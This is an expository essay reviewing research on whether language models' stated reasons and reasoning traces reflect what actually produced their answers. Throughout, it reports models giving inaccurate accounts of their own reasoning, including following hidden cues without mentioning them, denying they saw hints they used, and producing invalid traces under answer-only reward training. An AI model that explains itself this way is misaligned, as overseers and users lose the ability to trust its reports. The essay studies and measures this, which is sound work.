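When a model explains an answer it has already given, it continues a text that contains that answer. In most of the text a model learns from, a reason that follows an answer supports it, so the most likely continuation is a defence. Random sampling makes an accurate explanation harder. Suppose a model gives option (A) a probability of 60 percent and (B) 40 percent, and the software randomly picks (B). The model then has to explain an option it had ranked second. A complete explanation would mention the random draw, but few explanations do.

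However, the model doesn't have to invent its reasons. The network computes many layers of intermediate results for every token, and a mechanism called attention lets it read the results from all earlier positions when it generates a later token. Much of the computation that led to "(A)" is therefore available when the model writes "because". As Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) explain in *State over Tokens*, the software can store these results or recompute them from the text at each step, and the results are the same either way.

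*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* provides evidence that models sometimes use these earlier results. In one experiment from this 2026 study, researchers asked Claude models what word a sentence brought to mind, then replaced the reply with a random word. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident. The researchers then added the concept behind the word to the model's internal activity from before the reply, and the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's report must have depended on its earlier internal activity.

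G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models trained to act as assistants largely settle on the topic of an open-ended reply before writing its first word. When the researchers began the reply on a different topic, the models became less certain about what came next. The models could also report that someone else had written the start of a reply, but this relied on a separate mechanism that became active only just before they gave their verdict.

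Models' access to their earlier computation is unreliable. In another experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers planted a concept in the activity of Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. In one version, it detected one in only 18 percent of 50 trials. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this kind of test with large open models. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and they often made one up. Detecting that something influenced an answer is of little use for explaining it unless the model can also identify the influence.

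If the main cause is the model's commitment to its answer, nearly every explanation should support that answer. Right answers are usually easy to defend with true premises, so even a lucky guess should often come with a sound explanation. Wrong answers can't have sound supporting explanations, so the model has to rely on a false premise, leave something out or write an empty phrase. GPT-4 left things out when researchers told it to defend second-best answers. But commitment doesn't easily explain why GPT-4 gave meaningless explanations for five right answers on the emotional intelligence test, since right answers should be the easiest to defend.

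### Asking for reasons first

If a model is defending a choice it has already written down, asking for its reasons first should sometimes change the choice. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a survey about affordable housing. Three open models answered as American residents with a given political party and housing situation. They rated their support for a housing project and chose how to vote on it, both when it was an eighth of a mile from home and when it was two miles away.

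Each model answered 90 sets of questions in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by the choice. This gave 360 comparisons for each model and explanation format. The table shows how often the choice differed from the one the model made with no explanation.

| Model | Choice first, then reasons | Reasons first, then choice |
|---|---|---|
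| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

Asking for reasons first changed between a fifth and just over a third of the choices. The middle column is needed as a baseline because the models pick words partly at random and may give different answers even when the order stays the same. Relative to that baseline, asking for reasons first added 34 points for Gemma, 17 for Qwen and 9 for Phi. Gemma and Qwen became less supportive of the housing on average. Phi's changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out.

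The reasons changed along with the choices. All three models mentioned distance 14 to 34 percentage points more often when they wrote their reasons first. So when a model explains a choice it has already made, it may be defending a choice it would not have made if it had written its reasons first. The experiment can't show which order gives better answers, because a survey of opinions has no correct answers. It also can't show which reasons are more faithful.

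A request for an explanation can affect a choice in another way, because the model reads the request before it answers. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 models to choose between gambles, such as an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The gamble pays 4,000 on average, so someone who cares only about the average payoff would take it. The prompts asked for the choice alone, with one sentence of explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation.

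For most models that don't write a reasoning trace, asking for one sentence moved their choices closer to the option with the higher average payoff. Asking for mathematics often moved them away again. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, because both requests moved it away from that option. Four of the seven reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly changed their choices. One likely reason is that they had already worked through the problem in a trace, so the request added little.

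Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test deciding first and explaining first separately. Their prompts mentioned the choice before the explanation, which suggests that many replies came in that order. If so, the request for an explanation changed the choice before the model wrote one. A user who asks for an answer and reasons together may then get a different answer from a user who asks for the reasons later. Neither experiment included the leading models of late 2026.

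### Training that rewards only the answer

Developers often improve a model's reasoning by having it write out its reasoning and an answer, then using a program to check only the answer. If the answer is right, training makes the model more likely to write the whole text, including any faulty steps in the reasoning.

Traces in ordinary language are hard to check automatically, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a correct path and a trace of how A\*, a standard search algorithm, had found it. A\* keeps a list of cells it could visit next. It repeatedly visits the most promising one, judged by the steps taken so far plus the estimated distance left, and adds that cell's neighbours to the list. A program can check every line of such a trace and rejects the trace if,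 for example, it enters a wall or visits a cell that was never on the list.

The researchers also trained models on shuffled records, pairing each maze and its correct path with the search record of a different maze. They then trained both kinds of model further, rewarding only correct paths.

| Training | Right paths | Valid traces among right paths |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only, no traces | 10.0% | – |
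| Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Correct traces, then reward for right paths | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Shuffled traces | 83.3% | 0% |
| Shuffled traces, then reward for right paths | 99.5% | 0% |

The model trained on shuffled traces almost always found a correct path after writing a trace that had nothing to do with the maze. Rewarding it for correct paths improved its answers but did not make any of its traces valid.

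The reward didn't make traces less valid in this table, but it did in a second type of maze, which can contain loops. There, it raised the share of right paths from a model trained on correct traces from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, while the share of those paths with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. As a share of all mazes, right paths with valid traces fell from 46 to 39 percent and right paths with invalid traces rose from 11 to 50 percent, so the entire net gain came from paths with invalid traces. *Position* (2025), an essay from the same group, argues more generally that there is little reason to expect this kind of training to make traces more valid.

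A trace can help a model produce an answer without explaining that answer to a reader. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The notes have to be useful to that person, but they don't have to make sense to anyone else. The person could, for instance, write every number with 10 added to it and subtract the 10 on each return. An observer would misread the notes even though the solution depended on them. The analogy doesn't show what the shuffled maze traces store. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the extra text works like an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely.

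The maze results are limited evidence about chatbots. Nobody trains a chatbot on shuffled traces, and the checker rejects a trace for a single formatting error. The researchers also tested Qwen3-8B, a larger model already trained on ordinary text. They consider the results largely consistent with the others, but shuffled traces did no better than no traces on four of the five kinds of maze. The content of the traces clearly mattered on mazes with long corridors, where the model found 99.3 percent of paths after training on correct traces, 78.2 percent with no traces and 76.6 percent with shuffled ones. Every correct path it found after training on correct traces came with a valid trace.

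If this account is right, many right answers will follow unsound traces, and their share can grow as training improves accuracy. Wrong answers will follow unsound traces too, so a trace's soundness will be a weaker guide to whether the answer is right than a reader would expect. The physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues graded don't fit a strong version of this account, since only about 1 percent of the right answers from leading 2026 models depended on a false step. Those solutions were written for a reader, though, and the models' hidden traces may have been less tidy. The account also has little direct bearing on GPT-4's explanations on the emotional intelligence test, because GPT-4 wrote them after its answers.

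### Hard questions as a common cause

Poor explanations can accompany wrong answers even if neither affects the other. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. A model gets 90 percent of the easy questions right and gives meaningless explanations for 10 percent of them. It gets 40 percent of the hard questions right and gives meaningless explanations for 60 percent. Within each group, right and wrong answers are equally likely to have meaningless explanations. Across the whole test, however, about 53 percent of wrong answers have meaningless explanations, compared with about 25 percent of right ones, because most of the wrong answers are to hard questions.

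| | Right answers | With meaningless explanations | Wrong answers | With meaningless explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90 | 9 (10%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Hard questions | 40 | 24 (60%) | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| All questions | 130 | 33 (25%) | 70 | 37 (53%) |

Over the whole test, wrong answers are about twice as likely as right ones to have meaningless explanations, but only because most wrong answers are to hard questions and most right answers are to easy ones. GPT-4's rates on the emotional intelligence test were 26 percent for right answers and 67 percent for wrong ones. A similar mix of questions could explain much of that difference, even if the difference was too large to be due to chance.

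The maze experiments show that difficulty can affect both answers and traces. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on mazes whose A\* search records were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long, then tested it on mazes with shorter and longer records.

| Length of the A\* record, in tokens | Right paths | Valid traces among right paths |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 | 67.8% | 87.9% |
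| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

On the hardest mazes, the model found fewer paths, and nearly half of those it found came after an invalid trace. The longest searches were longer than any in its training, which may explain some of the drop.

Difficulty could be the whole reason that clear or well-structured explanations go with right answers. It can't fully explain the link between soundness and correctness, which must exist even among equally hard questions, because a sound explanation that supports an answer guarantees that the answer is right. Difficulty can also combine with the other causes, as when a hard question forces a model to guess and the model then writes an empty defence of the guess.

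### Data that would separate the accounts

The most useful data would come from asking one model each question many times and collecting an explanation each time. The model will get some questions right on some attempts and wrong on others. Comparing the explanations for right and wrong answers to the same question holds difficulty constant, and averaging the differences across questions gives an overall result. If the model in the invented example answered one of its hard questions 100 times, about 60 percent of the explanations would be meaningless whether the answer was right or wrong, and the 27-point gap in the combined figures would disappear.

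Researchers could also put a right or wrong answer in the model's reply, then ask the model for its reasons. The results of the two tests would depend on which account is correct.

| Account | Right and wrong attempts at the same question | Explanations of a planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate processes | The explanations are much the same and often argue for the same option. | The planted answer makes little difference. |
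| Commitment | Each explanation supports its own answer, and those for wrong answers rely on false or missing facts. | The explanation defends whatever the researchers planted. |
| Reward for answers only | Many right attempts follow unsound traces. | The test does not apply, because a trace comes before the answer. |
| Difficulty alone | Meaningless explanations are equally common for right and wrong answers. | Quality depends on the question and not on the planted answer. |

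A planted answer is an imperfect substitute for a real one, because a model may distinguish it from an answer it generated. Testing the effect of rewards requires comparing copies of one model before and after training. One copy would be rewarded only for right answers, and another would also be rewarded for valid steps. If answer-only rewards cause the mismatch between answers and explanations, then after training the first copy should give right answers with unsound reasoning traces more often than the second.

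Data from the economics experiment in *Wrong and More Confident* could show whether incoherent explanations still go with wrong answers when the model and the problem stay the same. The experiment produced 4,560 sets of five explained attempts, each set by one model at one version of a problem, with every attempt marked for correctness and coherence. This makes it possible to compare the coherence of right and wrong attempts within the same set. Going by the published consistency scores, the answer changed roughly 2,900 times within those sets, although some changes were from one wrong answer to another. The GPT-4 study doesn't allow this comparison, because it asked every question three times but collected explanations in only one run.

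## Do stated reasons track what produced the answer?

Vzorin and colleagues took GPT-4's uneven explanations as support for their idea that its answers and explanations have different origins. It is tempting to go one step further and conclude that the stated reasons don't reveal what produced the answers. That argument needs three premises:

1. The quality of the explanations does not follow the correctness of the answers.
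2. A good process tends to produce right answers, and a bad process wrong ones.
3. A truthful report of a good process is a good explanation, and a truthful report of a bad process is a poor one.

If the second and third premises hold, truthful explanations should be better for right answers than for wrong ones, so explanations that don't show this pattern can't be truthful reports.

The first premise is doubtful, because 25 explanations are too few to establish it and the best explanations in the ConceptARC puzzles clearly went with right answers. The second holds only loosely, since a guess can be right and careful reasoning from a factual error can lead to a wrong answer. The argument fails at the third premise, because graders judge whether an explanation is well reasoned, not whether it describes how the model reached its answer. A muddled explanation can accurately describe a muddled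 process, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is sound but doesn't describe how it did the addition.

Four invented students show that every combination is possible.

| | Explanations are better for right answers | Explanations are equally good for right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Works through each problem and reports the working, mistakes included | Guesses every answer and says so |
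| **Unfaithful** | Remembers answers from an old exam and writes textbook derivations, both more successfully on familiar topics | Always picks the longest option and writes a fluent defence of it |

A teacher who marks a student's answer and explanation can tell whether each is right, but not whether the explanation describes how the student reached the answer. Checking that the explanation supports the answer wouldn't show this either. More than 90 percent of the models' rules in ConceptARC supported their answers, but the models may not have used those rules to produce them.

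### Changing the supposed cause

A better test changes something that might have caused the answer and checks whether the answer and the reasons change with it. Suppose a researcher asks a model where a musician would put a guitar after a concert, (A) in its case or (B) in the trash, and the model chooses the case. The researcher then adds one adjective before "guitar" and asks again in a new conversation. The replies below are invented.

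| Added word | Answer | Explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "smashed" | B | "A smashed guitar is no use to anyone." | names the word that changed the answer |
| "smashed" | B | "Musicians travel light and throw things away." | leaves out the word that changed the answer |
| "red" | A | "A case protects the instrument." | rightly ignores a word that made no difference |
| "red" | A | "A red guitar needs a case to protect it." | names a word that made no difference |

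The researcher knows that the second explanation is unfaithful only because the model chose the case when the guitar was intact, since nothing in the explanation itself shows this.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to test current language models with hidden cues. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the method. The researcher adds a hint that favours an option the model did not choose. The hint can be a statement such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", or a set of example questions whose correct answers are always in the same position. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researcher checks whether its reasoning trace mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test on three small open models, and the trace left out the hint in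 at least 80 percent of the switches. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites tests in which reasoning models denied seeing hints that they were using.

Zaman and Srivastava object that a reasoning trace can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They generated 128 traces per question. When the hint came from a professor, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts almost 90 percent of the time. The other two models stayed below 50 percent, and extra attempts hardly increased how often hints hidden in formatting or metadata were mentioned.

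The figure for Gemma is less reassuring than it seems. If every question were alike, a model that mentioned the hint in only 13 percent of its traces would have an 89 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). A user normally sees one attempt. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not make the rest of a trace false, and they found that replacing the trace with dots often changed the answer even when the trace never mentioned the hint. But someone reading a trace that omits the hint still doesn't learn why the model switched answers.

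Newer models also follow cues without mentioning them. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), all 15 reasoning models tested, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, did this more often when the cue came through a tool than when it came from the user, by 3 to 21 percentage points. All 15 also left implicit user cues unmentioned more often than explicit ones. A single faithfulness score can therefore be misleading, because a model may acknowledge one kind of influence and omit another.

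### Inserted words in 62 models

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*. They tested 62 open models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Half were pretrained models, which only continue a text, and half were versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, answered commonsense questions, and picked which of two sentences defies common sense.

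The researchers inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. Most of the resulting sentences were odd, so the researchers kept only the 5 percent that another model rated most natural. They tested 20,000 insertions per task and recorded whether each one changed the answer and whether the explanation contained the inserted word.

An earlier measure counted only how often explanations mentioned the words that changed the answer. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues instead used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

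φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

Of the words that changed the answer, the explanations mentioned *a* and left out *b*. Of the words that didn't change it, they mentioned *c* and left out *d*. Invented figures for 1,000 insertions, 100 of which change the answer, show how the measure treats explanations of different lengths.

| Explanations | Mention a word that changed the answer | Mention a word that did not | φ |
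|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 0.28 |
| Long | 80 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 0.24 |
| Repeat the whole question | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | no correlation |

Longer explanations mention more of the real causes of an answer, but also more irrelevant words. Siegel and colleagues found this trade-off when they asked models for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". Length also explained much of the apparent difference in faithfulness between pretrained and instruction-trained models. The pretrained models imitated the human explanations in their prompts, so they wrote more on tasks where people had written more. After the researchers accounted for length, neither kind of model was clearly more faithful.

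Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the larger models' explanations mentioned more of the words that affected the answer and fewer of those that didn't, so the improvement did not come just from writing more.

This is good evidence that explanations carry some information about what caused an answer, but it doesn't show that a model can observe its own workings. Siegel and colleagues point out that a competent model may solve a simple problem as people would and then give the reason people would give. The explanation would be correct because it came from the same common sense as the answer. For example, anyone could guess that "smashed" explains why a guitar went in the trash.

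The test also misses some causes. If a question already contains a sufficient reason for an answer, adding a second one doesn't change the answer, even if the model uses both. An explanation also passes if it contains the inserted word in any context, including "it doesn't matter that the guitar is smashed". The test does not penalize incoherence, so an explanation that an expert would call meaningless could still receive the top score for faithfulness.

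### Which attribute decided the choice?

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether models can name the factor that mattered most in a choice that depends on several. Four models, including GPT-5-mini, chose between two drugs, two policies or two software tools. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither option was better on all of them. The model had to reply with its choice and the most important attribute, as in "A. Safety."

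Freedman and Toni estimated what drove the choices by collecting 4,800 responses for each model and theme and fitting a logistic regression, which assigns each attribute a weight. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight times the difference between the two options on that attribute. The weights below are invented.

| Attribute | Weight | Drug A's lead over drug B, in levels | Contribution |
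|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | +1 | +1.2 |
| Safety | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Durability | 0.4 | +2 | +0.8 |
| Adherence | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.1, which the regression converts into a 75 percent chance of choosing A. Efficacy contributes most in A's favour, so it counts as the driver. If the model answered "A. Durability.", its stated reason would not match the driver.

On new problems, the regression predicted 80.4 percent of the models' choices, and the stated attribute matched the estimated driver 61.0 percent of the time. The match rate varied by model, reasoning setting and theme, from 37 percent for GPT-5-nano without reasoning to 85 percent for GPT-5-mini with it. Turning reasoning on raised the match rate in all three themes for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B. The match rate fell in all three for Ministral 3, but turning reasoning on for that model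 required switching to a separately trained version.

The 61 percent should be compared with what a model could score by guessing. Picking one of four attributes at random would identify the one that drove the choice 25 percent of the time. A model could score higher by naming any attribute on which its chosen option is better, since there are often only one or two. If the ratings were uniformly random, this strategy would identify the right attribute about 77 percent of the time when the number of advantages has no effect on the choice, and 59 percent when the model always prefers the option with more of them.

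The comparable figure for the real models is about 76 percent. The regression predicted their choices correctly in 80.4 percent of cases. In the rest, an attribute that favoured the model's actual choice could not match, so the 61.0 percent match rate is divided by 80.4 percent. The match rate alone is therefore weak evidence that the models could accurately report what had driven their choices.

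In a follow-up experiment, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the model's stated attribute differed from the one the regression estimated was driving the choice, and removed each attribute separately. Removing the estimated driver changed the choice 59 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the stated attribute. The regression was therefore a better guide to the cause than the model's explanation, although the stated attribute often mattered too.

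Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have "limited verbal access" to what drives their decisions. The models' choices follow stable priorities that their explanations only partly express. In control versions with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3 percent of cases, so they weren't naming attributes arbitrarily. Some mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice. In the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, the stated attribute differed from the one that drove the choice 42 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

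### Reporting preferences that researchers chose

A weakness of such tests is that a model may name the right attribute because most people would care about it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this by giving models arbitrary preferences. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 fictional buyers. Each buyer gave five attributes random weights between −100 and +100, so a condo buyer called Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models saw 50 choices per buyer but never the weights.

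The researchers then asked the models to make new choices and, in separate conversations, to report how heavily they were weighing each attribute, so the models could not work out their preferences from their choices.

| Correlation between reported weights and those the model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
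| After also practising accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the researchers had not taught, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the new weights, so common sense can't explain the correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. Practice on examples of correct reports for other buyers also improved reports about choices that the training had never covered. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found for people is about 0.80.

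This result is compatible with limited verbal access, even though it seems to contradict it. A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70 percent of the variation in the weights unexplained, so access is still partial. The tasks also differ, because Plunkett and colleagues asked about general weights and Freedman and Toni asked about individual decisions. A buyer can know that price usually matters most to them without knowing that the balcony decided one particular purchase.

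Plunkett and colleagues show that two models from 2024 can be trained to give accurate reports, at least about the weights in this kind of choice. They don't claim that the models introspect. Learning to choose low ceilings may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth as someone who likes them, without any inspection of the choice itself.

### Does an explanation help predict the next answer?

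Another way to test a stated reason is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. GPT-4's remark about pork in Casablanca failed this test because GPT-4 gave the opposite answer about pork belly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes-or-no judgments about real records, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their judgments. They also answered moral dilemmas. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

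The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent, so every model's explanations helped, but even the best gave only slightly more than a third of the possible improvement.

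Mayne and colleagues also replaced the explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more helpful for predicting its behavior, even when the other model was stronger. This is the best evidence so far that explanations from recent models contain more than an outsider's plausible guess. It doesn't establish that the stated reasons caused the answers, since a description of a model's habits can help predict its answers without explaining what caused any one of them.

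Among GPT-5.2's explanations, 7.7 percent pointed all five predictors to the wrong answer, as did 6.4 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle was a respectable reason, but GPT-5.2 can't have based both choices on it.

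### Can readers see which sentences mattered?

A reasoning trace could contain the real causes of an answer and still mislead readers who can't tell which parts mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested 80 people with university degrees on traces of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solving easy school mathematics problems. The researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later one. If the rewrite changed the later sentence's meaning, that sentence depended on the deleted one.

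Eighty people answered 50 questions, each showing a reasoning trace with four marked sentences, only one of which affected the target sentence. They picked the right one 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. That difference is too large to be luck, but it amounts to two extra correct answers out of 50 per person. Spending longer on a question did not help, nor did a background in science or technology.

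On 25 questions, at least half the people chose the same sentence, but that choice was right on only ten of them. Guessing would get ten or more of the 25 right about 7 percent of the time.

The average also hides a large difference between the models. People scored 38 percent on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21 percent on Qwen3's. A score below 25 percent suggests that readers of Qwen3's traces were following misleading cues.

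One of the questions shows what those cues might be. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model starts the next sentence differently. Most readers would probably pick the earlier sentence that restates the distances, but deleting that one changes nothing, presumably because the distance is still in the problem.

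This example also shows a problem with the test. The 60 metres matter to the solution, but they appear twice, so deleting one mention has no effect. Tests that insert words have the same limitation when the question already contains a sufficient reason for the answer. Readers may have been looking for the facts the solution needed, while the test measured which deletion would change the next sentence. The 29 percent result shows that people are bad at predicting the effects of such deletions, but it is weaker evidence that they misunderstand why the model reached its answer.

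### Coherence without grounding

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) argues that a model can act successfully without explaining its actions well, and can also explain well but fail. In the first of two engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to make programs run faster by changing how a compiler translated them into machine instructions. In the second, it adjusted the settings for training a small neural network. In each round, it read some measurements, proposed a cause for the problem and chose a change. An explanation counted as "grounded" if it correctly predicted how the measurements would then change.

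| | Compiler | Network training |
|---|---|---|
| The change helped | 72% | 60% |
| The explanation was grounded | 41% | 90% |
| Both, at least | 13% | 50% |
| Both, at most | 41% | 60% |

In Chacón Sartori's account, measurements of the compiler reveal little about causes, and the model often succeeded there but misidentified why. With the network, where measurements reveal much more, it often identified the problem but failed to fix it. Its explanations were coherent throughout, so Chacón Sartori argues that coherence is not evidence that an explanation is correct or that an action succeeded.

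The last two rows of the table, which are calculated from the first two, show a gap in this argument. The published rates don't show how often a grounded explanation and a successful change occurred in the same round. With the compiler, every grounded explanation might have led to a successful change, which would make the success rate 100 percent after grounded explanations and 53 percent after the others. With the network, the rates could be 67 percent and zero. The data are therefore compatible with a strong positive link between explanation and success in both tasks.

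The claim about coherence is also untested. Chacón Sartori did not measure coherence, reasoning that the required output format guaranteed it. But a model can still enter conflicting statements in the format's hypothesis and action fields. The 72 percent compiler success rate is uncertain too. It is hard to reconcile with a further experiment that varied how many past rounds the model could see, in which average success never exceeded 33 percent.

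An explanation is "grounded" here if it fits the world, whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer. In one case, the model changed a program to reduce cache misses, which slow down data fetching. The program ran about 1 percent faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed the same. The model was wrong about why the program ran faster, but it may have accurately reported its reason for making the change.

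The article is a useful example from outside exams of right answers with wrong reasons, and Chacón Sartori is right that understanding requires actions to be based on reasons. But the experiment didn't test whether the model's actions were based on its reasons. To test this, a researcher could replace the model's hypothesis with a different one before the model chose a change. If the model made the same change anyway, the hypothesis would not have been guiding its choice.

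### What would justify trusting a stated reason?

A stated reason deserves trust when changing the factor it names changes the answer and changing factors it leaves out does not. Researchers could apply this check to one of GPT-4's explanations on the emotional intelligence test. GPT-4 answered that Tatiana's irritation would grow because her colleague's second loan violated her expectations again, and it rejected anger because the question had not mentioned it.

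Both reasons can be tested. A researcher could add that the colleague had warned Tatiana he would take out a second loan, so the loan no longer violated her expectations. In a separate version, the researcher could add that she had been angry about the traffic that morning. If neither change affected the answer, the stated reasons probably didn't decide it, unless another reason was enough to produce the same answer. If changing the colleague's name affected the answer, the explanation left something out. The researcher would need to ask each version many times, in a new conversation each time, because GPT-4 sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Nobody appears to have run such a test on emotional questions, but anyone with access to a current model could do so in an afternoon.

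Users can't test every answer this way, so they need to know how often a model's reasons pass. The rate should come from the same model and similar questions, since the experiments with hidden cues show that the rate depends on how an influence reaches the model. Users should also compare it with how often an outsider who knew only the question and the answer could name the cause. If the outsider did just as well, the model's explanation would add nothing.

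The required rate depends on the stakes. Explanations that mislead one time in 13, like GPT-5.2's, may be acceptable for choosing a phone but not for deciding whom a hospital should treat. Even a high rate covers only the influences that researchers thought to vary. A researcher who varied only the number or age of the pedestrians might have missed the problem with GPT-5.2's principle, which a single swap of their sexes could expose.
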